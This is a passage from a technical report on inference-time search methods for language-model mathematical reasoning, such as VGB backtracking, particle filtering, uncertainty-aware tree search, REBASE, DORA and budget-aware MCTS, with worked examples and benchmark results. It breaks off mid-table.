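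Spare candidates help if they fail independently. Suppose a search keeps two prefixes at each choice, each with a 10% chance of being a mistake, and refills both places from whichever prefix is still good. If the mistakes are independent, both prefixes fail only 1% of the time, and 90% of searches still have a good prefix after ten choices. If the second prefix fails half the time when the first one does, that share drops to 60%. Shared failures may be common, because Yu and colleagues found that choosing prefixes almost at random kept a viable one more often than ranking them with their value model.

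### A small bias repeated at every step

Scoring errors can also build up even when no single choice is fatal. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show this in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* with a three-letter alphabet. The generator writes *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a text is valid if it contains no *c*. The aim is to sample all valid texts with equal probability.

The true value of a prefix with no *c* is the chance that the remaining letters also avoid *c*, which is 2/3 for each letter still to come. The scorer gets this right, except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. A simple sampler then chooses each letter with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the score:

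$$P(a)=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2+\varepsilon},\qquad P(b)=\frac{1}{2+\varepsilon},\qquad P(c)=0$$

With ε = 0.1, the sampler writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Each score is wrong by at most 10%, but the sampler repeats the same error at every letter. The total variation distance measures the combined effect as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

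| Length of text | Average number of *a*s, target | Average number of *a*s, sampler | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 200 | 209.5 | 0.37 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 838.1 | 0.66 |

The distance grows in proportion to ε times the square root of the length until it nears 1. At 1,600 letters, the number of *a*s in the sampler's output is almost two standard deviations too high.

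Every text is still valid despite this drift, because the scorer gives zero to any prefix containing *c*. The drift would matter to a developer who wants varied test cases for a program, but it might not harm a search that needs one right answer. Accuracy suffers only if whatever the scorer overrates also makes wrong answers more likely.

### A score that arrives one step late

In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the generator writes 0 and 1 with equal probability, but in the target distribution each letter is 1 about 73% of the time. The scorer gives each prefix the true value of the prefix one letter shorter. Its scores are always within a factor of two of the true values, but two prefixes that differ only in their last letter get the same score, so the sampler writes 1 only half the time.

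The scorer is still useful, because the score after each letter shows whether the letter before it was a good one. Similarly, in mathematics, a substitution may look harmless until the next line gives a negative length. A search that only moves forward can't use this information.

### A random walk that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, adds one option to the simple sampler, which is to delete the last piece of text. A piece can be a single token or a block. The method works as follows:

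1. The system starts with an empty text.
2. It gives each possible next piece a weight, equal to the generator's probability for that piece times the score of the extended prefix.
3. It gives deletion a weight equal to the score of the current prefix.
4. With probability one half it does nothing, which is a technical device to make the walk settle down. Otherwise it picks one of the options with probability proportional to its weight.
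5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of moves, then returns the text if it is complete and starts again if it is not.

Suppose the current prefix has a score of 0.6 and two equally likely continuations. If these score 0.7 and 0.5, their weights are 0.35 and 0.25, which add up to 0.6, so the walk is as likely to go back as forward. If they score 0.2 and 0.1, their weights add up to 0.15, and 80% of moves go back. The walk is therefore more likely to go back and remove the last piece when the scores ahead drop.

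The late scorer becomes useful for the same reason. In the middle of a text, the walk backtracks 65% of the time after writing a 0 and 41% of the time after writing a 1, so it gradually replaces 0s with 1s.

Backtracking also removes the bias in the three-letter example. The same score counts towards both entering a prefix and backing out of it by deleting its last piece. If the scorer overrates a prefix, the walk does both more often, and the two effects cancel.

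Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this works if every score is within a constant factor of the true value and a checker gives exact scores to complete texts. The distribution of complete texts can then be made as close to the target as the user wants. The number of moves grows with the square of the length, because the search goes back about half the time and so progresses slowly.

Many runs also stop on an incomplete text, so the total work grows with the cube of the text's length. A known modification reduces this to the square, but that is still a million moves for a text of 1,000 tokens. Long reasoning would need large blocks to limit the number of moves.

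The need for an exact checker is a more serious limit in mathematics, where the right answer is usually unknown while the model is running. VGB also has a weaker proven guarantee that doesn't need the checker and only requires the scores to be accurate on average over the target distribution. In that case, VGB still gives most good texts a reasonable share of the probability, but the number of moves the proof requires grows with the fifth power of the length.

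Beam search can fail even when the scores are exact. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, with the length set here to 20 letters, any text that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1/512. A text that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten letters are all 0, and nothing otherwise. A random completion succeeds only once in 1,024 tries, so the opening 1 has twice the value of the opening 0. A search that keeps only the highest-valued prefix picks 1 and earns 1/512, while sampling from the target distribution earns at least a third on average. The value of a prefix is the expected reward if the generator finishes the text alone, so it doesn't account for the search steering the later letters.

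### Tests of VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB with trained scorers on several small tasks. In the three-letter task, VGB stayed closer to the target distribution than the simple sampler, and its advantage grew with length. In a task designed to make values hard to learn at many positions, it found valid texts faster.

Another experiment used a small language model trained to write balanced brackets to compare VGB with two methods that choose among candidate blocks. No setting of either method beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct texts.

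For Python test cases generated by Qwen2.5-0.5B, VGB matched the target distribution of lengths better than the simple sampler, with an error of 69.8 versus 92.2. The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the test cases and on the share of distinct ones. VGB's 32-token sentences without the letter *e* were also more coherent, as rated by GPT-4o-mini.

None of these tests involved mathematical reasoning, and most of the benefits required extra computation. The tests are good evidence that backtracking reduces drift, but they don't show that it would make a reasoning model more accurate. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) extends the theory by proving that VGB is a special case of a broader family of random walks that can rewind.

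### Keeping more candidates

VGB makes its moves one after another, which is slow. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a parallel alternative called particle filtering. Particle filtering extends *N* prefixes at once, then draws *N* prefixes from the results at random, favouring those whose scores have risen. It can draw a strong prefix several times and can also keep a weak one.

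Golowich and colleagues prove that particle filtering can also control drift with an imperfect scorer. For a given accuracy, the number of candidates in their guarantee grows with the square of the length. If all the candidates run in parallel, the running time grows only in proportion to the length, while VGB's grows with the square of the length.

Even if every score is within a constant factor of the truth, any method of this kind that chooses which candidates to keep without looking ahead provably needs more candidates as the reasoning gets longer. The required number grows very slowly, roughly as log L / log log L, where L is the length of the reasoning.

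Golowich and colleagues also tested the method on mathematics, using a small Qwen2.5 generator and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. With 32 candidates, particle filtering was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the great majority of MATH500 problems. On ten of the problems, they varied how sharply the PRM's scores separated good candidates from bad ones. Settings that moved the scorer's distribution further from the target often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong prefixes but also remove some kinds of correct solution. A guarantee against drift from the target is therefore a poor guide to accuracy when one right answer is enough.

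Repeated random draws can also leave a search with many copies of a few prefixes. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) links this loss of variety to overconfident PRMs and adds a step to each round to keep the candidates diverse.

*Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes deletion reversible by keeping old prefixes in a pool. The pool stores them as text with their scores, so it takes little memory, but the generator has to reprocess a prefix before extending it again.

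Keeping the old prefixes is not enough by itself. If the search always extends the highest-scoring prefixes in the pool, it never returns to the ones it passed over, because the prefixes it has just extended stay in the pool and still score higher. The next round can choose only from those prefixes and their new continuations.

Tran and colleagues limit the effect of scoring errors by ranking only a random part of the pool in each round. Suppose two overrated prefixes outscore a good one, and the search samples half of a large pool and extends the best-scoring prefix in the sample. The good prefix is extended if it is in the sample and the other two are not, which happens about one time in eight. On mathematics benchmarks, the team reports the same accuracy as strong PRM-guided methods with a fraction of the tokens.

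### Scoring the same step several times

A search can also estimate which scores are reliable. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates a PRM's uncertainty with *dropout*, which randomly switches off part of the network. Developers normally use dropout only in training. Leaving it on during scoring gives a slightly different score each time, and a wide spread suggests that the PRM was trained on little similar text.

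Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search (UATS), works as follows at each step:

1. The PRM scores every candidate seven times, with a dropout rate of 7 to 10%.
2. The system calls a candidate uncertain if the variance of its scores is above 0.003, and stable otherwise.
3. It adds a bonus to the average score of each uncertain candidate. If the total comes within 0.04 of the best stable candidate's average, the PRM scores the uncertain candidate more times.
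4. The system divides the next round of continuations among all the candidates, giving more to those with higher updated averages.

The threshold of 0.003 should apply to the variance. The paper's formula applies it to the standard deviation, which would classify nearly every candidate as uncertain.

The bonus at step *t*, after *K* scores, is

$$0.3\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{K}}$$

At the fifth step, with seven scores, it is 0.20. An uncertain candidate therefore gets more scores if its average is within about 0.24 of the best stable candidate's. An adaptive version uses a small network, trained by reinforcement learning, to adjust the thresholds and budgets during the search.

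### What the theory assumes

Song and colleagues support the method with two bounds. Let *V₀* be the chance of success at the start and *T* the number of steps. Suppose that a share *q* of the steps includes a candidate unlike the PRM's training data, that the search chooses wrongly at such a step with probability at least *ρ*, and that each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by at least *Δ*. Then a search that trusts single scores has

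$$\text{expected accuracy}\le V_0-T\,q\,\rho\,\Delta$$

If *q* = 0.2, *ρ* = 0.5 and *Δ* = 0.05, the search loses at least 10 percentage points over 20 steps and 20 points over 40. The loss grows linearly with the number of steps. The calculation is much like the survival arithmetic, except that a mistake does limited damage instead of making the search fail.

Song and colleagues prove that the loss grows no faster than *q*√(*T* ln *T*) for a search that averages repeated scores and adds a bonus. Increasing the number of steps, *T*, from 20 to 40 then multiplies the bound by about 1.6, instead of the 2 expected from linear growth.

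In this proof, every candidate at a step has the same number of scores and therefore gets the same bonus. The bonus doesn't change their ranking, so the improvement comes entirely from averaging. The better bound doesn't cover the version of UATS that the team tested, because the proof needs the number of scores per candidate to grow in proportion to the step number, whereas UATS starts with seven at every step and adds more only for some candidates.

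Averaging several scores for each candidate helps with random errors. Suppose eight candidates are equally good and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will be too high by 0.14 on average, because the search picks the candidate whose score has the largest upward error. Averaging seven independent scores for each candidate reduces this overestimate to 0.05.

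The more important assumption is that the scores are right on average. If a PRM consistently overrates a certain kind of mistake, more scores make the estimate more precise but don't remove the bias.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, give evidence that this assumption often fails. They divide the error of a score *r* into two parts, where *V*ˡ is the prefix's value under the model that produced the training labels and *V*ᵍ is its value under the generator in use:

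$$r-V^{g}=(r-V^{l})+(V^{l}-V^{g})$$

The first part comes from limited or imperfect training. The second part is positive whenever the generator is weaker than the labelling model, no matter how well the training went.

The team trained a PRM on mathematics problems with images and compared its scores with the success rates of repeated completions. When the same model produced the labels and the completions, the errors on familiar problems centred on zero. When a weaker 2-billion-parameter model generated the completions, the scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems. Park and colleagues found the same overestimation in text-only mathematics. As with Value-Guided Search, the mismatch misdirects a search only if it changes how siblings rank.

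### Results on MATH500 and AIME

Song and colleagues tested five generators with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, each with three PRMs. These are the averages over all 15 pairs and over budgets of 4 to 256:

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.1% | 10.6% |
| Beam search | 64.6% | 10.6% |
| DORA, which spreads its budget over distinct lines of reasoning | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| UATS, fixed settings | 70.6% | 15.9% |
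| UATS, adaptive | 72.4% | 17.4% |

The paper's text reports a score of 73.73% on MATH500 for the adaptive version, but its individual results average 72.39%. On AIME, the adaptive version beats DORA by just over one problem out of 30. It leads with all 15 pairs, which makes luck less likely, though all were tested on the same 30 problems.

Removing the uncertainty estimates from the fixed version lowered accuracy in all three generator-PRM pairs tested. On MATH500, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for a Qwen generator with the matching Qwen PRM and by 6.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B with the Math-Shepherd PRM. This fits the idea that uncertainty estimates matter most when a PRM scores unfamiliar text. On AIME, however, the matching pair had the larger drop.

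Removing the uncertainty estimates also removed the averaging, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. Scoring every candidate seven times and ranking by the average alone would separate their effects. The comparison also doesn't include a majority-vote baseline. The generators write ordinary step-by-step solutions, not the long chains of a reasoning model.

To compare methods fairly, the team timed generation and scoring on the same hardware. Generating one step of about 56 tokens took 571 milliseconds, and one scoring pass took 32 milliseconds. Scoring a candidate step seven times therefore adds about 39% to the time needed to generate it.

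The comparison would favor UATS less if it counted arithmetic operations. By the counting rule used earlier for Value-Guided Search, scoring a step with seven passes of a 7-billion-parameter PRM takes at least seven times as many operations as writing it with a generator of the same size. On a busy server, where scoring takes capacity away from generation, UATS may lose some or all of its advantage.

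### When to favour uncertain candidates and when to penalise them

Song and colleagues give a real example from a beam search on MATH. The Math-Shepherd PRM gave a higher score to a step with a calculation error than to a correct one, but its score for the wrong step was much less stable:

| Step | Score | Variance | Standard deviation | Score minus one standard deviation | Score plus one standard deviation |
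|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.85 | 0.032 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.85 + 0.18 = 1.03 |
| Right | 0.76 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.76 + 0.03 = 0.79 |

Subtracting one standard deviation from each step's score ranks the right step first, as does subtracting any amount above about 0.6 standard deviations. Adding one standard deviation widens the wrong step's lead. UATS would score the wrong step more times, which helps only if that step's average score then falls below 0.76.

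The same paper describes the opposite case, a correct step with unusual wording that gets a low and unstable score. A penalty would lower the score further, while a bonus might keep the step from being discarded. High variance shows that a score is unreliable, but not whether it is too high or too low.

Whether to favour or penalise uncertainty depends on what happens next. Favouring it makes sense if the search can keep a candidate and learn more about it, because a wrong guess wastes only some computation. If the system is about to return an answer, it should be cautious, because it can't correct an overrated answer later. Deleting a prefix is also final, so there is reason to keep an uncertain one when the beam has a spare place. A beam with two places could keep both steps in the table and use later scores to choose between them. With only one place, applying the penalty would have led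 to the right choice in this case.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, combine optimism and caution in one system. Their PRM, BetaPRM, predicts a success rate *μ* and a concentration *κ*, which is high when the prediction is reliable. The standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

A score of 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.20 if *κ* is 3, but only 0.06 if *κ* is 39. The PRM learns *κ* from the number of successes among 16 completions of each prefix. Training penalises it for giving a high *κ* to a score that is far from the observed success rate. One pass gives both the score and *κ*, so the system doesn't have to score each step repeatedly.

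The system generates answers in batches and ranks them by a pessimistic score, which is their average score minus a penalty for uncertainty. It stops and returns the leader if the leader's pessimistic score is higher than every rival's optimistic score. Otherwise it takes the rival with the highest optimistic score, cuts it at the first step with a low pessimistic score (or at the most uncertain step, if there is none), and writes new endings from there.

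Li and colleagues tested this on four mathematics benchmarks, most of them with images. With a fixed set of 16 answers from InternVL2.5-8B, penalising uncertain steps raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard PRM, depending on the model used to build the PRM. Part of this gain may come from differences in training, because the standard PRM had no penalty. The adaptive system used 17 to 34% fewer tokens than best-of-16 and was 0.7 to 2.0 points more accurate in all eight comparisons.

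Replacing the learned reliability with an uncertainty computed from an ordinary PRM's score alone lowered accuracy on the MathVision benchmark from 26.0% to 22.4% and increased token use. Ignoring uncertainty altogether used the fewest tokens but lowered accuracy to 21.4%.

Qiao and colleagues make the score more cautious by using a PRM with several output layers that score the same prefix, then giving extra weight to the lower scores when combining them. At one setting of this weight, two equally trusted scores of 0.9 and 0.5 combine to 0.61 instead of their average, 0.70. If both scores are 0.70, the result stays at 0.70. The method therefore lowers the combined score only when the output layers disagree, and it can't correct an overestimate that they all share.

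In tests with 16 answers per question, this caution raised average accuracy on four image-based benchmarks from 55.7% to 56.5%, compared with 54.3% for a majority vote. The 0.8-point gain is about as large as the variation between training runs on a single benchmark.

The evidence for penalties comes mainly from choosing among finished answers, so it may not apply to pruning. A builder can check this by ranking the siblings in each pair from the earlier test by average score, by average minus one standard deviation, and by average plus one standard deviation. If neither adjustment picks the better sibling more often than the plain average does, the uncertainty estimate is not worth using for pruning, although it may still help in deciding where to use more computation.

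## Choosing a search method

Search methods differ mainly in how they divide the next continuations among the existing prefixes after each round. These differences matter most when a score is wrong.

### Dividing one budget in five ways

In the earlier problem of the triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15, suppose the generator has written four first steps and the system can afford four continuations. The numbers are invented:

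| First step | PRM score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A1: find an angle and round it | 0.80 | 20% |
| A2: the same approach in other words | 0.78 | 20% |
| B: use Heron's formula | 0.60 | 90% |
| C: set up coordinates | 0.50 | 60% |

The PRM overrates the rounding approach, which usually misses the exact answer.

*Independent sampling* ignores the scores and continues each step once. *Beam search*, set to continue each kept prefix twice, keeps A1 and A2. *DVTS* compares steps only within the same tree, so if one tree contains A1 and A2 and the other contains B and C, it extends A1 and B twice each.

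*REBASE*, from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, gives each prefix a share that grows with its score. With a budget of *N*, scores *Rᵢ* and a temperature *T*, prefix *i* gets

$$B_i=\text{round}\left(N\,\frac{e^{R_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/T}}\right)$$

continuations. At *T* = 0.2 the shares are 1.60, 1.45, 0.59 and 0.36, which round to 2, 1, 1 and 0. When a solution finishes, REBASE reduces the budget by one, and it stops once it has *N* finished solutions.

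In this example, REBASE gives the rounding approach three of the four continuations, partly because the generator proposed it twice. *Every Rollout Counts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents *DORA*, which corrects for such repetition by using a text-embedding model to measure how similar the prefixes are and lowering the weight of near-duplicates. If A1 and A2 each count half, the shares become 1.30, 1.17, 0.95 and 0.58, so each step gets one continuation.

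Suppose the generator then finishes every continuation without further pruning. The table shows the expected share of right answers, both with the misleading scores above and with scores equal to the true values:

| Method | Continuations of A1, A2, B, C with misleading scores | Right answers, misleading scores | Right answers, accurate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
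| Beam search | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 20% | 75% |
| DVTS | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 55% | 55% |
| REBASE | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 37.5% | 82.5% |
| DORA | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 47.5% | 82.5% |

Beam search loses the most when the scores are misleading, because it drops both good approaches. The DVTS result depends on how the steps are grouped into trees. If A1 had shared a tree with B, and A2 with C, DVTS would have kept A1 and A2 and done as badly as beam search.

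All four search methods use the scorer at every step, so they can repeat the mistake, though DVTS at least never drops a whole tree. Independent sampling uses a scorer only at the end, if at all.

### MCTS on the same tree

MCTS can return to a step it passed over. In a common version, each pass starts at the question and follows the child *s* of parent *p* with the highest value of

$$\frac{W(s)}{m_s}+c\,P(s\mid p)\sqrt{\frac{\ln m_p}{m_s}}$$

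Here *m* is the number of nodes in a branch, *W* is the sum of their scores, *P* is a prior that favours children with higher scores, and *c* sets how much the search explores. The first term is the branch's average score. The second is a bonus for branches the search has rarely tried.

Suppose *c* is √2, each pass adds one node, and the steps after A1 and A2 each score only 0.30 because the rounding has become visible:

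| Branch | At the start | After the pass through A1 | After the pass through A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **1.31** | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| A2 | 1.28 | **1.30** | 0.93 |
| B | 1.01 | 1.04 | **1.06** |
| C | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The search therefore explores B on its third pass. If every later step on the rounding approach had also scored 0.80, the search would not have reached B until its eighth pass. MCTS can recover from a wrong early score, but only quickly if later scores expose the mistake. Each pass also depends on the earlier ones, so MCTS is harder to run in parallel than beam search.

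Wei and colleagues recommend MCTS for long problems whose early scores are misleading, and simpler score-guided search when time is short or the scores are well calibrated. They also suggest averaging the scores in a branch when the scorer is noisy, and using the branch's best score when a program gives a clear pass or fail.

### How far to trust the scores

*Every Rollout Counts* uses the reliability of the scores to derive the best way to allocate *N* continuations among *k* prefixes, with the aim of getting at least one right answer. It treats each prefix's chance of success as uncertain, with an average equal to its normalised score *wᵢ* and a concentration *κ* that is high when the scores are reliable.

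If the scores are exact, the best choice is to give every continuation to the top prefix. If *κ* is close to zero, each prefix is almost certain either to succeed or to fail, so a second continuation of the same prefix adds nothing and the budget should spread out. In between, the allocation is approximately

$$B_i\approx(N+k\kappa)\,w_i-\kappa$$

Dividing the four misleading scores by their sum gives weights of 0.30, 0.29, 0.22 and 0.19. With *κ* = 1, the allocation is nearly even, at 1.4, 1.3, 0.8 and 0.5. With *κ* = 4, it is 2.0, 1.8, 0.5 and less than zero, so A1 and A2 get almost all of it. Beam search therefore suits a scorer that has proved highly reliable. The derivation assumes that prefixes succeed or fail independently. Near-duplicate prefixes violate this assumption, and DORA is designed to correct for that.

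*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* gives a formula for how many candidates a scorer can handle. Suppose one candidate is right, its average score is higher than the others' by *Δ*, and all scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of *σ*. The best wrong score rises as the search adds candidates, and it overtakes the right candidate's average at about

$$\hat n=1+e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

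candidates. A builder can restate this in terms of sibling accuracy. In the paper's beam search, a width of *k* produces *k*² candidates per step. By this formula, a width of 2 needs a sibling accuracy of about 85%, and a width of 4 needs about 95%.

The paper's assumptions do not justify its treatment of *n̂* as the point beyond which search is likely to do harm. If the errors are independent and the right candidate scores higher on average, choosing the top score beats choosing at random, however many candidates there are. The losses with perplexity therefore need another explanation, such as a consistent bias toward a certain kind of wrong step. The formula is more useful for judging when widening the search will bring little benefit.

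### How the best method changed in early comparisons

In 2024, Snell and colleagues showed that no single method was best for every question. For each of their five difficulty levels, they picked the method that did best on half the questions and tested it on the other half. Having the model revise its answer worked better on easy questions, where the first attempt is often nearly right. Harder questions were more likely to benefit from fresh samples or tree search.

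Choosing the search method by question difficulty matched best-of-N's performance with about a quarter of the compute. That figure excludes the 2,048 samples per question used to measure difficulty, so a deployed system would save compute only with a difficulty estimate that takes far less of it. The PRM's training data also mattered. A PRM trained on human labels of GPT-4's solutions was easy to exploit with PaLM 2, even by best-of-N, so the team trained a new one on PaLM 2's own completions.

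*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-N, beam search and DVTS and found that the best choice also depends on the generator and the PRM. In the earlier Hugging Face experiments, DVTS beat beam search on easy and medium problems when the budget was large. This fits the small tree above, because a larger budget gives beam search more chances to fill up with versions of one overrated step.

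REBASE did well in its original tests, which used a 34-billion-parameter PRM and a vote weighted by its scores. These are the results on MATH500:

| Generator | Independent samples | REBASE | Generation compute, sampling vs REBASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% with 256 | 45.0% with 32 | 6.4 times as much |
| Llemma-7B | 45.5% with 256 | 46.8% with 32 | 6.8 times as much |
| Llemma-34B | 46.7% with 64 | 49.2% with 32 | 1.7 times as much |

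The compute figures appear to leave out the PRM, since they grow in proportion to the generator's size. Including the PRM should not change the ratios much, because both methods score nearly everything they generate. REBASE beat sampling on the harder problems and about matched it on the two easiest levels. MCTS did worse than sampling at every budget, partly because it left many solutions unfinished and so had fewer votes.

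Wang, Li and colleagues later compared the methods with Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. On MATH500 with a budget of 256, beam search scored 63.6%, DVTS 62.0% and REBASE 67.4%. DORA scored 68.7% with a budget of 64 and used 3.5 times less total computation than REBASE, counting the PRM and the embedding model. Its lead was again largest on hard problems.

These generators all write short solutions. Tests on reasoning models are fewer and less favourable. Beam search hurt the performance of both reasoning models that Park and colleagues tested, although Value-Guided Search improved results on long chains. This report has no comparable results for REBASE or DORA on long reasoning, so they may not rank above beam search there.

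### Search under a fixed token budget

A service that charges by the token may give each question a fixed token budget. Ordinary MCTS uses the budget only to decide when to stop, so it may start branches that it doesn't have enough tokens left to finish. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) proposes BG-MCTS, which adjusts its search as the budget runs down.

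Let *ρ* be the fraction of the budget that remains. BG-MCTS multiplies the exploration bonus by *ρ* and gives unfinished deeper prefixes a bonus that grows as *ρ* falls. It also compares extending an existing child with writing a new one. The score for writing a new child of *p* is

$$\mu(p)+\rho\,\sigma^2(p)$$

where *μ* and *σ*² are the mean and variance of the existing children's scores. Early in the search, BG-MCTS is therefore more willing to add alternatives where the existing ones differ. Late in the search, it concentrates on finishing what it has.

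The team tested budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 generated tokens, with GenPRM-7B as the scorer. These are the averages over the three budgets:

| Generator | Task | Independent samples | MCTS | BG-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500, level 5 | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500, level 5 | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH500, level 5 | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
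| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 4.8% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Independent sampling beat ordinary MCTS in five of the six rows, while BG-MCTS won in all six. The lead of BG-MCTS was small on AIME, where it was 2.6 points for Qwen3-32B, or between one and two of the 60 problems.

The budget also excludes the tokens generated by the scorer, GenPRM, which writes an analysis before each score. Tree search needs a score for every step, while independent sampling needs one for each finished answer. If the budget had covered all generated tokens, sampling could have generated many more answers. The sampling baseline also returned its highest-scoring answer rather than the most common one, so these results do not show whether BG-MCTS beats a majority vote.

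Miyamoto and colleagues switched off Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode because it used too much of the token budget. With 30,000 tokens, a modern reasoning model may finish only one or two chains on a hard problem, which leaves few tokens for tree search.

The team's physics test gives an idea of what search could do with a much better scorer. The team scored each prefix by completing it five times and comparing the results with the reference answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, MCTS averaged 23.7% and BG-MCTS 24.6%, compared with 14.7% for a vote among independent samples. A builder can't expect these results in a real system, which has no reference answer.

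### Four uncertainty profiles

A decision point's *uncertainty profile* describes how varied the generator's proposals are and how reliably the scorer ranks them. The sibling test from earlier sections measures both. Proposals count as varied if their estimated values differ, so eight wordings of the same equation count as uniform. The scorer is reliable if it keeps a viable continuation much more often than a random choice would.

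| Proposals | Scorer | Suggested method | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Reliable | Beam search or REBASE; DORA if many proposals repeat one approach | Measured on short solutions, with less evidence on long chains |
| Varied | Unreliable | Independent samples with a vote | Measured on both |
| Uniform | Reliable | Keep writing until the proposals diverge; go back if all the values are low | Mostly inferred |
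| Uniform | Unreliable | One chain or a small vote | Mostly inferred |

When proposals vary and the scorer is reliable, pruning moves computation to better lines of reasoning. The REBASE results support this for short solutions. Among the pruning methods, proportional allocation is a safer default than a narrow beam because it can keep exploring a lower-scoring approach with little computation. For long chains, that preference is an inference from the small-model results.

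When proposals are varied but the scorer is unreliable, pruning is likely to destroy valuable variety. Independent sampling preserves it, and voting relies on agreement among complete answers instead of early scores. Cinquin and colleagues found that PRM-guided tree search did not beat best-of-N, even though it used more compute. Scoring uncertain candidates several times helps only with random errors. If memory limits force some pruning, DVTS is a reasonable compromise because one bad score can affect only one tree.

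Wu and colleagues prove that as the number of samples grows, majority-vote accuracy approaches the share of questions for which the generator's most likely answer is right. If the right answer appears in 30% of samples and one wrong answer in 40%, more samples make the vote more likely to pick the wrong one. Such questions need a scorer that can recognise the right answer even when it is less common. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, which rules out most proofs and much code.

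When the proposed continuations are nearly identical, ranking them wastes computation, even if the scorer is reliable. A longer block gives them time to diverge, and a higher sampling temperature may help. If the scorer's values are all high, one chain is enough. If they are all low, the mistake probably came earlier, and the system should restart or delete some text, as VGB does. None of this helps if the generator almost never writes a good line, as on Snell and colleagues' hardest questions.

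Search has little to gain when the proposals are uniform and the scorer is unreliable. For easy questions, Wei and colleagues prefer a small vote or re-ranking to a large search. But the majority answer can be wrong, as it frequently was for GPT-4.1. If the generator confidently repeats the same mistake, the remedy is a stronger generator or an outside check, such as running a program.

### Where to branch and which branch to keep

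The profile can change many times within a single chain. A model may copy down the question, choose a method, and then do a long calculation that would be nearly the same in every sample. Extra samples are most useful when the model is choosing the method.

The generator's own uncertainty can help find that point, but it doesn't show which alternatives are good, as the triangle example showed. A system can therefore use the generator's confidence to decide where to branch and an external value model to decide which branch to keep.

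This division also requires much less scoring if the value model runs at two uncertain points per chain instead of at every step. The danger is that a confident mistake never triggers a branch, so the value model never compares it with an alternative.

### DeepLook step by step

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLook*, use confidence for both jobs. Their method branches where confidence drops and then chooses the branch whose continuation is most confident:

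1. The generator writes its main chain in segments of 512 tokens. The system averages the DeepConf token confidence over each segment.
2. After a warm-up of four segments, it compares each new segment with a window of the last eight, including the new one. A segment at or below the window's 10th percentile is uncertain. The uncertain state lasts until confidence rises 2% above the threshold.
3. The system deletes the uncertain segment and writes 64 alternatives to it, each 512 tokens long.
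4. It extends every alternative by another 512 tokens, which it uses only for scoring. The average confidence over this extension is the *lookahead confidence*.
5. The alternative with the highest lookahead confidence becomes the main chain, as long as that confidence reaches the threshold and exceeds the deleted segment's. If none qualifies, the system picks the alternative that was most confident in its first 512 tokens.
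6. The system also finishes some of the other top alternatives. It keeps between 10% and 25% of the 64, and keeps more after a larger drop in confidence.
7. It repeats steps 3 to 6 at most once more, then takes a majority vote over the main chain and the finished branches.

Lookahead confidence replaces a value model. The idea is that a bad step may look normal at first but lead to later text that the model is less confident in. It still measures confidence and does not depend on the correct answer.

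On AIME 2025, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 73.3% when it looked 32 tokens ahead and 83.3% when it looked 512 tokens ahead, a difference of three problems. Combining ranking with voting also worked better than using either alone. On HMMT 2025, the same model scored 61.9% with ranking alone, 64.0% with a vote over unranked branches, and 69.3% with both. Branching at uncertain points but picking a branch at random gained only 0.1 points over a single greedy chain.

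### DeepLook's results

Yang and colleagues tested four reasoning models on four competitions with 30 problems each. DeepLook matched or beat the aggressive version of DeepConf in 12 of the 16 combinations, with 87.3% fewer tokens on average. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, so the team claims equal accuracy at a lower cost. Here are five of the combinations, with DeepLook's token use converted into the number of average complete chains that would use as many tokens:

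| Model and benchmark | Vote among 512 | DeepConf | DeepLook | DeepLook's tokens, in complete chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
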